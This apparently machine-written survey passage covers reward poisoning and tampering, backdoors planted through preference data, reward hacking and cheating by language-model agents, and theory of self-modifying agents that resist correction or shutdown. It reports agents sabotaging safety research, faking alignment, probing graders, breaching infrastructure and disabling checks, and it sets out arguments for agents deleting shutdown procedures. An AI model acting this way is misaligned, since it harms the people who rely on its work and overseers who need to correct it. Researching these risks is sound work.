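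When the attacker falsifies the reward on 40% of visits to the goal, the average reward there is still positive, at a fifth of its true value, so an agent that weighted all rewards equally would keep going there. These agents gave recent rewards more weight. A few penalties in a row taught them to avoid the goal, and they then stopped collecting the true rewards that would have corrected the mistake. This also explains why the attacker needed the fewest false rewards in total when it attacked on every visit.

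### Poisoned feedback for language models

Developers of language models often collect comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model on these pairs, then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. An outsider can poison the data for either method by reversing some of the marks. *GREAT* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which poisoning 1% to 5% of the data was enough to steer a model.

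The two methods differ in how easily such an attack succeeds. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) reversed the preference labels on pairs whose prompt contained a trigger phrase. They were trying to create a backdoor, so that the model would comply with harmful requests when the phrase was present and behave normally otherwise. In a small Qwen model trained with DPO, the attack worked on 92.8% of test prompts when 1.5% of the pairs were reversed, and on all of them at 2%. When they poisoned a reward model instead, reversing even 5% had almost no effect.

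That seems to favour reward models, but developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers before they collect any comparisons, and an outsider may have poisoned those examples too. Sanderson and colleagues found that honest preference training reduced the success of a backdoor planted this way to nearly zero, but left it dormant. When the reward model was poisoned as well, the attack worked on the larger models they tested, although neither part of it had worked alone. A developer who checked the two training stages separately would therefore have found nothing wrong with either. A round of honest DPO between the two stages largely removed the backdoor.

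Some attacks need no access to the training data, because companies also train models on ordinary users' up and down votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a single user who voted for false answers and against true ones. When 200 of 2,000 training examples came from such votes, a seven-billion-parameter model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 51% to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%.

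The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. A hundred votes for false financial headlines, mixed with 10,000 honest ones, still led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the honest votes failed to cancel the false ones because they concerned other subjects. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for pretraining and fine-tuning, where adding honest data hardly changed the effect of a given number of poisoned samples. If the number is what counts, a large dataset offers little protection. An attack that needs 200 poisoned examples would then need 10% of a dataset of 2,000 but only 0.02% of a dataset of a million, so a percentage measured on a small dataset may make an attack on a large one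 look much harder than it is.

Poisoning can more easily make a model choose a false statement from a list than state it unprompted. When Hillel and colleagues let the model answer in its own words, most of the false facts disappeared, and a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 produced them in only 16% of answers. By contrast, insecure code appeared in 60% of the model's programs after 200 poisoned examples. They think it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to overwrite facts it has learned. With DPO, the effects on false facts were much weaker, at 11% for multiple choice and 5% for free answers.

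*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), which is mainly about poisoned benchmarks, reports a similar gap between the answers models prefer and the answers they write. After DPO on data with 10% poisoned pairs, two models favoured the attacker's answer on nearly all of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5% for one model and 1.3% for the other. This preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts.

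Developers can replace human votes with automatic graders, such as programs that check answers to mathematics problems. Sanderson and colleagues consider this kind of training essentially robust to poisoned preferences because it uses no preference labels. Attackers can still poison the training prompts, however. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) implanted a hidden trigger for harmful answers with about 200 poisoned prompts, roughly 2% of the training data, without altering the grader.

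### The delusion box

An agent that controls its own sensors can alter its observations just as an outside attacker can. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, and the program can turn the incoming observation into any other. At first the box leaves every observation unchanged. The gridworld tile from which every tomato looks watered is a delusion box with only one setting.

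Ring and Orseau consider four kinds of ideal planner, with unlimited computing power, that differ mainly in what they score.

| Agent | What it scores | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in its observations | Sets the reward to the maximum at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Whether its observations show that it has reached a goal | Produces the observations that count as success |
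| Prediction-seeking | How often it predicts its next observation correctly | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many hypotheses about the world its observations rule out | Makes no consistent use of it |

The knowledge seeker is the exception because the box can only return what the agent has programmed into it. Such observations rule out few hypotheses about the outside world, so the agent would learn little about that world if it used the box all the time.

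The reward seeker uses the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to that, and let r̄ be its average reward without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it uses the box, it expects at least P, because it receives the full reward of 1 whenever the box is real. If it doesn't, it expects at most P r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes full reward in every world without a box. Using the box is better if P > P r̄ + 1 − P, which simplifies to

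P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that earns 0.5 on average will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. For an agent that earns 0.9, the threshold is about 91%. Good performance delays use of the box, but only an agent that always earns the maximum has no reason to use it.

Researchers call it wireheading when an agent takes over its reward channel and gives itself the maximum reward. A wireheading agent can remain active. The reward seeker changes only the reward and can still receive accurate information about its surroundings, whereas the goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace what they observe. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can change the agent's code. In a simplified case, where the only alternative is a program that collects no reward, the best reward seeker acts exactly like an agent that aims only to preserve its own code. It must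 keep its program intact to keep receiving the false reward, so it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to repair it.

Ring and Orseau argue for these conclusions and give proofs only where possible. The conclusions apply to planners that are built to maximise the stated score and have already discovered the delusion box, and a trained neural network may meet neither condition.

### Why the agent cannot tell from the reward alone

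An agent might instead treat the reward it receives as evidence about the true reward, and avoid places where the two seem to differ. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked whether this could work in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They added a corruption function C to the Markov decision process. In state s the true reward is R(s), but the agent observes C applied to R(s), and the corruption can differ from state to state. In their example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function turns every reward in the shower into the maximum and leaves rewards in other rooms unchanged. The model applies whether a fault, an intruder or the agent causes the corruption.

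Without some limit on what C can do, the problem has no solution. Suppose a delivery robot spends each of 100 steps either at a door or in the stairwell, and its sensor shows a reward of 1 in the stairwell and 0 at the door. These readings could both be right, or they could both be wrong, with a true reward of 0 in the stairwell and 1 at the door. The robot gets the same readings in either case, so it behaves the same way. Spending x steps in the stairwell earns it x if the readings are right and 100 − x if they are wrong. A robot given the true rewards would earn 100 in either case, so the first robot falls short by at least 50 in at least one of them.

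This shortfall is called regret. Everitt and colleagues use the same mirror-image argument to prove their impossibility theorem. If every true reward and every corruption is possible, then every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

Their second theorem is more surprising because it assumes an easy problem. The agent can move wherever it likes, most states have a high true reward, and only a few have false readings. In the worst case, an agent that maximises the observed reward and an agent that uses it to infer the true reward both still do almost as badly as possible. If ten states might be corrupt and only two are, each agent can lose an average of 0.9 per step out of a maximum of 1. The second agent fails because it cannot tell which readings are false. It settles on the reading that seems the best sign of high true reward, which may come from a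 corrupt state.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a shower breaks a robot's reward sensor, every reading the robot takes in the shower comes from the broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can also learn a state's reward while it is somewhere else. A supervisor might evaluate the shower while the robot is in the kitchen, or the robot might learn from stories about what people value.

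Suppose there are two rooms, each truly worth 0 or 1, and the agent knows that its readings are false in at most one room. With ordinary feedback, it can read a room's value only while in that room. If it reads 0 in the first room and 1 in the second, the true values could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. With decoupled feedback, it can read both rooms' values from either room. If it reads 0 and 1 from both, those must be the true values, because any other values would mean that both rooms gave false readings.

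If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can find a state's true reward by observing it from more than 2q states and taking the majority. At most q of the observations are wrong, so the correct ones outnumber them. A single observation from a state known to be safe is also enough. Everitt and colleagues proved that under these conditions an agent that can reach every state learns all the true rewards in finite expected time, and its average regret then falls towards zero.

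This is a strong remedy for faulty sensors, but it depends on having enough honest observations of the same thing. The user votes in *LLM Hypnosis* included no honest majority on the invented animal, because thousands of honest votes went to other subjects and perhaps none concerned it. A majority also would not help if the raters all shared the same mistaken belief, or if one attacker controlled many of their accounts.

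### Tampering and cheating by language models

Everitt and colleagues use "corruption" for any difference between the observed and the true reward, so the term covers both gaming and tampering. One of their examples is of gaming, which Anthropic calls specification gaming: a boat in a racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. The designers could stop this by rewarding race position, but a better scoring rule does not help if the agent can change the recorded score, so that kind of agent needs a grader it cannot reach.

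Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) gives a clear recent example of tampering. The researchers first trained a model on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early so that the test system recorded a pass, or redefining equality so that every comparison returned true. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning in real Anthropic coding environments that were open to these tricks. The model learned to use them, and its behaviour also got worse elsewhere. It sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. Because the researchers had taught the model about the tricks beforehand, the experiment does not show how often a model would discover them unaided.

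Later evidence covers more models but a different kind of misconduct. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents difficult assignments in ten categories and planted opportunities to cheat, such as a file containing the answer. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In most categories, cheating meant looking at hidden answers or another candidate's work, which left the grader intact. The rates therefore measure willingness to break the rules for a better result, rather than how often agents tamper with the grader.

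In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein, and the checking program rejected its first seven attempts. The model found a colleague's submitted designs and wrote that it should not look at them because using them would misrepresent its abilities, but it opened the file with its next command. Telling agents not to cheat often reduced cheating substantially but did not eliminate it, and agents that suspected their honesty was being tested did not cheat less. Phan and colleagues also found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less on matched tasks even when they found an opportunity.

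Some of the other incidents they review come closer to tampering. The UK AI Security Institute found agents probing the evaluation software to see whether it would reveal the solution. Anthropic undid part of a training run after agents began to address reviewers whom their instructions had never mentioned. Those reviewers were part of the reward channel, so an agent that influenced them could change its feedback without touching any software. In a more serious incident, OpenAI agents under evaluation with reduced safeguards compromised research infrastructure and then broke into a separate company, Hugging Face. OpenAI found that reward gaming contributed to the incident.

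### Whether trained agents want reward

Ring and Orseau's reward seeker pursues reward because its designers defined it that way. Critics of the wireheading argument object that training does not necessarily produce such an agent. A training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever came before it, and the resulting policy may have no concept of reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. If it did not even learn to seek the coin, there is little reason to assume that it wanted the number in its reward channel.

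A follow-up to the coding experiment supports part of this objection. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable almost eliminated its blatant misbehaviour. If reward for cheating had been enough to make the model misaligned, telling it that cheating was acceptable should have made little difference.

The objection is a much weaker reason to expect no tampering. Suppose the delivery robot, while exploring, writes a larger number into its counter by chance. Training will make that action more likely, like any other action that raised the count, even if the robot has no desire for reward. Reward poisoning by an outsider works in the same way. Reward can also favour tampering indirectly. According to Phan and colleagues' summary, Anthropic's 2024 study of reward tampering showed that rewarding a model for simpler forms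 of gaming can lead it to tamper with its reward.

The critics are therefore right that training on reward does not prove that an agent will seek out a delusion box it has never encountered. But an agent that met one, or something similar, during training may well have learned to use it. It matters to the designers whether their agent seeks reward or has merely acquired a habit. An agent that seeks reward should work honestly when it believes that honest work scores best, and cheat when it believes that cheating does. An agent with a habit of editing tests may edit them even when nobody is scoring its work. Højmark and colleagues treat this as a question about each particular model, and try to measure how far a model seeks reward by instilling contrasting beliefs in it.

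## Whether a rational agent would change its own code or goals

A delivery robot that writes a larger number into its own counter tampers with its reward but keeps its goal. If it can also edit its program, it could instead replace the goal with one that is already satisfied. Whether a rational agent would do this depends on how it evaluates futures in which it has changed. Some agents would rewrite their goals at the first opportunity, while others would resist any change, including corrections by their designers.

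### Omohundro's argument that agents preserve their goals

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that self-improvement would lead almost all advanced AI systems to protect their utility functions from modification. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on that paper, sets out the steps in the argument.

In this argument, an intelligent system is anything that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it, whether it is a neural network, a theorem prover or something else. Those actions include changes to its own software and hardware. A better algorithm helps with every later decision, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to improve itself.

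Such changes are also risky, because a mistake lasts as long as an improvement does. If a chess program accidentally removes its goal of winning, it will from then on play badly by its present standard. It therefore has a reason to study its own workings before editing them, and to state its goal explicitly, since later versions will also make edits and could easily damage a goal buried in complicated code.

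Omohundro then uses the expected utility theorem from economics to argue that the explicit goal will be a utility function. According to the theorem, an agent that does not act as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function can lose resources for nothing. For example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could pay to travel in circles forever. A system that examines its own code can look for all such inconsistencies, including those that competitors have not yet found and exploited, and it has a reason to remove each one unless the fix would take too many resources.

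A rational agent would use its current utility function to decide whether to replace that function. Suppose an agent that loves books considers a change that would make it want to burn them. It predicts that it would burn books after the change, judges that outcome by its current love of books, and rejects the change.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. First, an agent might have a utility function that refers to its own stored form, such as one that rewards the agent for every second in which the stored function reads zero. That agent does best by overwriting the function. Second, an agent that is short of storage might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to need. Third, an agent might change its goal to influence somebody else. Suppose thieves steal parcels from a robot, and chasing a thief takes more resources than a parcel is worth. A robot that values only deliveries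 will never chase them, and thieves who know this will keep stealing. If the robot starts to value chasing thieves for its own sake, and the thieves can see that it does, they may stay away and more parcels will arrive.

The step to an explicit utility function is the weakest. The theorem requires only that an agent act as if it had one. Language-model agents rarely have one, and they are too inconsistent to come close to acting as if they did. For them, the argument is a prediction about where a long process of self-improvement might lead. Omohundro describes the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The last step also assumes that the agent scores its future by the goal it has now.

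### A model in which each action also selects a successor

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) presents a formal model in which that assumption can be true or false. One part of each action affects the world, such as by turning a robot's wheels, and the other names the policy that will choose the agent's next action. In a second version of the model, the agent names its next utility function instead, and its next policy is whatever is best according to that function. The agent can leave itself unchanged by naming its current policy or utility function again.

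Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification, because the rule that turns the agent's whole history into its next action stays the same. The model assumes the agent can make any change at any time, which few real agents could do. This assumption makes a reassuring result more useful, because an agent that declines every harmful change when all are available will also decline them when it has fewer options.

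The utility function u gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later scores by γ. To compare two actions, the agent has to predict who will choose its later actions and decide which utility function to score the results with. Let π be its present policy, π′ the policy that the action installs, and u′ the utility function that the action installs. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by the value Q that they assign to an action:

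- A hedonistic agent uses Q = E[u′ + γV(π)], and V scores every later step by the function the agent will have at that time.
- An ignorant agent uses Q = E[u + γV(π)], and V scores every later step by the present function u.
- A realistic agent uses Q = E[u + γV(π′)], and V again scores every later step by u.

E stands for the average over what the agent might observe next, and V for the discounted total from the next step onwards. The hedonistic agent scores outcomes by the goal its future self will have. The ignorant agent scores them by its present goal but predicts that it will keep following its present policy, even if it installs a different one. The realistic agent also scores them by its present goal, but it predicts what its successor will do.

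Suppose γ = 0.9 and the delivery robot scores 0.5 a step by delivering parcels. It is considering a new utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. With that function it would have no reason to deliver anything, and would score only 0.1 a step by the original goal, from parcels that happen to end up in the right place. Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, a constant score is worth ten times its value per step. The table counts from the next step, when the change takes effect.

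| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 1 × 10 = 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | Keeps |

### Why the three agents behave as they do

Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, no policy is better than one that always installs the function that returns 1, because no step can score more than 1 and this policy scores 1 at every step. A hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its successor's behaviour would make the same choice, because the successor will give a score of 1 to anything it does.

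After the change, the agent may behave arbitrarily badly by the standard of its original goal. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep its perfect score, much like the reward seeker with a delusion box. Alternatively, it might not care whether anybody switches it off. The paper leaves open which outcome to expect, but it warns that agents built to maximise the utility they register at each step, as in reinforcement learning, have this incentive to change themselves.

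The theorem on ignorant agents states that two policies have the same value if they take the same actions in the world and differ only in the successor they install at one step. The agent predicts that its present policy will continue in both cases, so the choice of successor does not affect its calculation. It therefore has no reason to make or avoid a harmful change. If the robot in the example happens to rewrite its goal, it gets 1 instead of the 5 it expected.

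Some models, such as Markov decision processes, keep the agent's program outside the modelled world. In Muehlhauser's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explains that an agent built on such a model can predict that a falling anvil will destroy its sensors, because its body is part of the environment, but cannot predict that damage to its program will change how it chooses.

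The third theorem supports Omohundro. If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will do equally well by the original utility function. Suppose the robot considers a successor that behaves like the present policy except after a fire alarm, when it would lose 0.2. The alarm has a 1% chance of sounding at the next step, so installing the successor would reduce the robot's expected total by 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0018. A perfect maximiser will avoid this loss by keeping its present policy. The policy in charge at the next step is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

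The theorem still allows a realistic agent to make some changes, such as installing a faster program that makes the same choices, or one that would behave badly only in situations that never arise. Designers could try to prevent self-modification by penalising it in the utility function, but the penalty would also block useful changes such as the faster program, and the theorem shows that a realistic agent does not need it.

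An earlier result by Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. This guarantee offers little protection because it also holds for ignorant agents, which may avoid modifying themselves by luck. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties at random.

### The chess agent and the Simpleton Gambit

In one of the paper's examples, an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. After each move it receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, and its utility function is the latest reward. The agent discovers a bug in the interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent makes the replacement and then only has to stop anyone from reversing it. A realistic agent predicts that its successor would no longer try to win, so it keeps its original utility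 function.

But the realistic agent may still cheat if it can also alter the chess program so that every message reports the maximum reward. Its original goal is to receive reward, and a steady reward of 1 has a value of 10 under that goal. The theorem guarantees only that the agent will keep its utility function, so it does not rule out this kind of wireheading. Omohundro proposes defining the goal by what should happen in the world. A chess robot whose goal is to maximise the number in its win register can simply increase the number, but one whose goal is to win games gains nothing by doing so. Such a goal is difficult to write because the agent still has to infer from its observations whether it has won.

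*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) presents another hard case, in which the environment can read the agent's code. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes the thought experiment as an offer of more reward than the agent could get any other way, if it makes itself unable to do anything except one default action. A utility-maximising agent accepts. If the robot from the table can earn 0.5 a step by working and 1 a step as a simpleton, accepting is worth 10 and refusing is worth 5. The robot accepts because it has kept its goal, so a drive to preserve goals does not always preserve an agent's abilities.

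The agent may be wrong about the offer. If a simpleton earns nothing when the offer is false, an agent that believes the offer is genuine with probability p expects 10p from accepting, so it will accept once p exceeds one half. If it is mistaken, it cannot reverse the decision. An outsider could exploit this by making a false offer look genuine, which would be an observation attack with a permanent result.

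The reassuring theorem does not apply to the gambit, because it assumes that what the agent observes does not depend on how it has modified itself. The same assumption excludes Omohundro's robot that deters thieves by changing its goal, since the thieves respond to the change. The assumption is reasonable for an agent whose code nobody else can read, but less so for commercial agents, whose developers inspect them and use what they find to decide what to do next.

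### Small mistakes and unknown consequences

The realistic robot rejected a successor because of an expected loss of 0.0018. Few real agents could calculate that precisely. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent that may choose any course whose expected total is within ε of the best. They call it an ε-optimiser, and they proved that if it can modify itself, its expected loss from step t onwards may be as large as

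min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) ).

The reason is discounting. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) δ at the first step. The agent tolerates a loss of up to ε measured at the first step, so it may install a successor that loses up to ε/γ^(t−1) measured at step t. The only other limit on this loss is 1/(1 − γ), the largest loss possible.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss grows tenfold about every 22 steps. It rises from 0.01 to its maximum of 10 after 66 steps, at which point the agent's behaviour may be worthless. An agent that makes errors of the same size at each decision but cannot modify itself never loses more than 0.01. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With γ = 0.99, the possible loss takes more than 900 steps to reach its maximum of 100.

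The formula averages over everything the agent might observe, so in an unlucky case the damage can come much sooner. Suppose the robot installs a successor that becomes useless after a certain signal, and the signal has a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving at the next step. If it arrives, the robot loses at most 9, so the expected loss is at most 0.009, which is within the robot's tolerance.

None of this lowers the agent's own discounted score, measured at the start, by more than 0.01. The people who depend on the agent later bear the loss. Tětek and colleagues point out that designers may use a discount factor only because it makes planning over a long future manageable. In that case, the agent's indifference to later losses does not reflect what anybody wants.

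Other imperfections do not compound in this way. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 with the same numbers. This limit is the same at every step because each successor is optimal by the slightly wrong goal. Wrong beliefs about the world can cause a larger loss. If the agent's probabilities for its next observation are off by up to 0.01, the limit is about 1.65 out of a possible 10, but it does not rise over time either. A wrong discount factor also causes a loss that does not grow with further self-modification.

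These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would deteriorate so quickly. They also assume that the agent can change anything about itself and that nobody corrects it. Still, every real agent is at best almost rational, and the result shows that the 2016 theorem's guarantee does not extend to such agents. A designer cannot rely on the theorem merely because an agent's mistakes are small.

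Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it. Their example is a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. The collision is a self-modification because it changes how the rover will act, but the rover may regard it as an ordinary bump. An agent that correctly predicts how it will act after editing its own files may still not know that hitting a rock can change its behaviour.

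Better prediction would help, but it may be impossible to list every action to watch for. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent as a physical system made of parts that can change and can work against one another. The agent is part of the world it has to model, so its model has to fit inside that world. Tětek and colleagues add that without a clear boundary between agent and environment, it may be impossible to define exactly what counts as self-modification. For example, if a robot persuades a technician to install a new program on it, the change comes through the environment but still results from the robot's actions.

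### Resistance to correction

The third theorem is reassuring only if the original goal was right. Suppose the delivery robot's goal counts parcels, and its designers later notice that the robot blocks fire exits and want to install a new goal that penalises this. The corrected robot would deliver slightly fewer parcels and earn 0.4 a step by the old goal. The present robot therefore values the correction at 4 and its absence at 5, and it would accept any loss below 1 to prevent the change. It rejected the "always 1" goal by the same calculation, which does not distinguish a harmful change of goal from a repair.

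Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets its designers correct it. Everitt and colleagues list resistance to modification as the main risk of realistic agents. Omohundro similarly argues that a chess robot has a reason to prevent anybody from unplugging it, because it can't play chess once it is off. An ignorant agent would not resist correction, because it does not foresee that a new goal would change its choices, but for the same reason it might damage itself.

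A realistic agent may also have a reason to remove safety features from its code. LessWrong, a discussion forum that covers AI safety, gives the example of an agent that wants only to make paperclips but whose code contains a shutdown procedure. Shutting down would lead to fewer paperclips, so the agent would prefer that the procedure never run, and it can delete the procedure without changing its goal. Similarly, suppose the delivery robot has a speed limit that is not part of its goal. If it earns 0.5 a step with the limit and could earn 0.6 without it, deleting the limit raises its expected total from 5 to 6.

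This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes a policy that is already optimal for the utility function. A policy with an external speed limit is not optimal, so the agent can improve on it. Designers who want a restraint to last must include it in the goal or keep it where the agent cannot change it.

Omohundro doubts that restrictions on self-modification would hold, because an agent denied access to its own machine code will try to get around the restriction if changing the code would serve its goal. Designers might instead give the agent an aversion to editing itself, but it could build a second program to do the work, or run a new layer of software on top of the old one and edit that. An agent that could defeat any operating system could also defeat this kind of protection, but the argument does not show that a less capable agent could.

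Self-modification can also stop an agent from learning what its designers want. In some proposals, an agent starts with a rough utility function and replaces it as it learns more about human values. A realistic agent scores the future by the rough function, so it would rather modify itself to stop learning. The problem arises because learning replaces the function, which would not be necessary if a fixed function already referred to whatever people turn out to value.

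Exploration is vulnerable for a similar reason. Designers often make an agent try random actions so that it discovers things it would otherwise miss. These actions usually lower the agent's expected score under its current beliefs, so it may change its code to remove them. Ring and Orseau describe an extreme case, an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. If it becomes convinced that a certain action would delete its program for one step, it never tries that action again, so it would never find out if the danger had passed.

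The deterioration that Tětek and colleagues describe makes an agent's resistance to correction more serious. Designers could limit the damage by checking the agent regularly and restoring an earlier version when its behaviour gets worse. But a realistic agent whose goal has drifted would evaluate that repair by its new goal, so it has the same reason to prevent it. Tětek and colleagues see their result as another reason to study how people could keep the ability to correct an agent.

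### When improvements destroy the ability to learn

A self-modifying agent may keep its goal but lose the means to pursue it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study agents that change how they learn. Their agent accepts any change that it can prove, from the evidence it has, will immediately raise its utility. This test is weaker than that of the realistic agent, who takes the whole future into account.

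Suppose a robot records the time of day and whether a corridor was blocked, and uses the records to predict blockages. Its rule calculates a polynomial in the time of day and predicts a blockage whenever the result is positive. With a polynomial of degree 1, the prediction can switch between clear and blocked at most once a day. With degree 9, it can switch up to nine times, so some polynomial will fit any pattern of blocked and clear in ten records made at different times of day. A perfect fit to ten such records is therefore no evidence that the rule will work tomorrow.

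The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of examples for which a family of rules can produce every possible pattern of labels. For polynomials of degree d, it is d + 1. If the robot adds a degree whenever doing so raises its utility, each step may look like an improvement while the VC dimension grows without limit.

Wang and colleagues treat all the rules that an agent could reach by modifying itself as a single family. They prove that the agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if this family has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability, is that some number of examples is enough, whatever process generates the data, to make the learned rule's error probably close to the lowest in the family. If the VC dimension is at most K, standard results give a sufficient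 number of examples. If it is infinite, then for any number of examples there is a larger set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way, so the labels the agent has seen do not restrict the rest.

The limit has to apply to all the versions the agent could become, taken together, and not just to each one separately. A family that contains a single fixed rule has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that can choose among a million such rules may be able to fit every pattern of labels on as many as 19 examples, since 19 examples have 524,288 patterns.

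The proof that an agent will destroy its ability to learn depends on a rather artificial utility function, which includes a bonus for a higher VC dimension. A change that raises the dimension without worsening the fit is always available, so the agent keeps accepting such changes. Without the bonus, an agent might stop early, and the theorem does not show how often it would. Wang and colleagues argue that the danger remains for any agent whose changes have no limit. They compare such an agent to a coding agent that keeps revising its tools and templates until it passes a visible set of tests, and so adapts itself to those tests.

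Their remedy is a gate with two conditions. Before the agent sees the validation data, which is a set of examples kept separate from the training data, the designers fix a family of permitted rules and a limit K(m) on its VC dimension. The limit depends on the number m of training examples. The gate accepts a change only if

- every rule available after the change belongs to the permitted family, and
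- the error on the validation data falls by at least 2ε + τ.

Here ε is the largest difference to expect between a permitted rule's validation error and its true error, and τ is the improvement that the designers require. The factor of 2 is needed because the old rule may be better than it looks by ε and the new one worse by ε. Suppose that ε is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, so that the validation error has to fall by at least 0.05. A change that reduces it from 0.20 to 0.14 passes. The old rule's true error is at least 0.18 and the new one's is at most 0.16, so the true error falls by at least 0.02.

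With high probability, then, every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ, which also limits the number of changes. If the robot starts with a true error of 0.20 and the best permitted rule has an error of 0.05, the gate can accept at most 15 changes of at least 0.01 each. The gate rejects real improvements that are too small to distinguish from chance. Halving ε takes roughly four times as much validation data. The agent can reuse the validation data for many changes only if nobody adjusts the permitted family or the thresholds after looking at the results.

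The guarantee assumes that all examples come independently from one fixed source. A delivery robot breaks this assumption when it changes its route, because it then sees different corridors at different times. The designers also need to calculate a reliable upper limit on the agent's VC dimension, which may be hard for a complicated agent when several parts change together. The cap is also often stricter than necessary. Many large neural networks predict well although their VC dimension is far too high for the standard guarantee, so an agent that exceeds the cap loses the guarantee but may still predict well.

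The gate also checks how accurate the predictions are, not what they are used for. A robot that gets better at predicting which photographs will fool its grader could satisfy both conditions.

The guarantee holds only while the gate stays in place. An agent that can edit the gate may have a reason to loosen it, because a looser gate would let through changes that raise the agent's utility. Wang and colleagues suggest that designers make the gate unchangeable, enforce it from outside the agent, or require every change to the gate to pass another gate that preserves the same limit. They do not claim to have solved the resulting regress, in which each new gate also needs protection.

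## Experiments with agents that rewrite themselves

Since 2025, researchers have built coding agents that edit their own programs, test each change and build on the versions that do well. The realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe instead works out what a successor will do before installing it. Testing changes in this way has raised scores on coding tests a great deal. In some experiments the agents also became less safe, and in one an agent disabled the check that was measuring it.

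### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Gödel machine, proposed by Schmidhuber in 2003, is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that such proofs are impossible in practice. For example, a new testing tool may help an agent that uses one model but confuse an agent that uses another, and there is no way to prove in advance which will happen. Their system therefore tests each rewrite instead of requiring a proof.

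It starts with a single coding agent, a language model in a simple scaffold with two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views and overwrites files. The model's weights never change, so every self-modification is an edit to the scaffold. Each round has four steps:

1. **Selection.** A fixed rule picks a parent at random from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but any agent in the archive can be picked.
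2. **Diagnosis.** A model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at the test tasks and proposes one feature to add. The prompt for this step is also fixed, and it asks for general improvements.
3. **Editing.** The parent receives the proposal as an ordinary coding task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. **Evaluation.** The new agent attempts ten coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. It joins the archive as long as its program runs and it has kept that ability, even if it scores lower than its parent.

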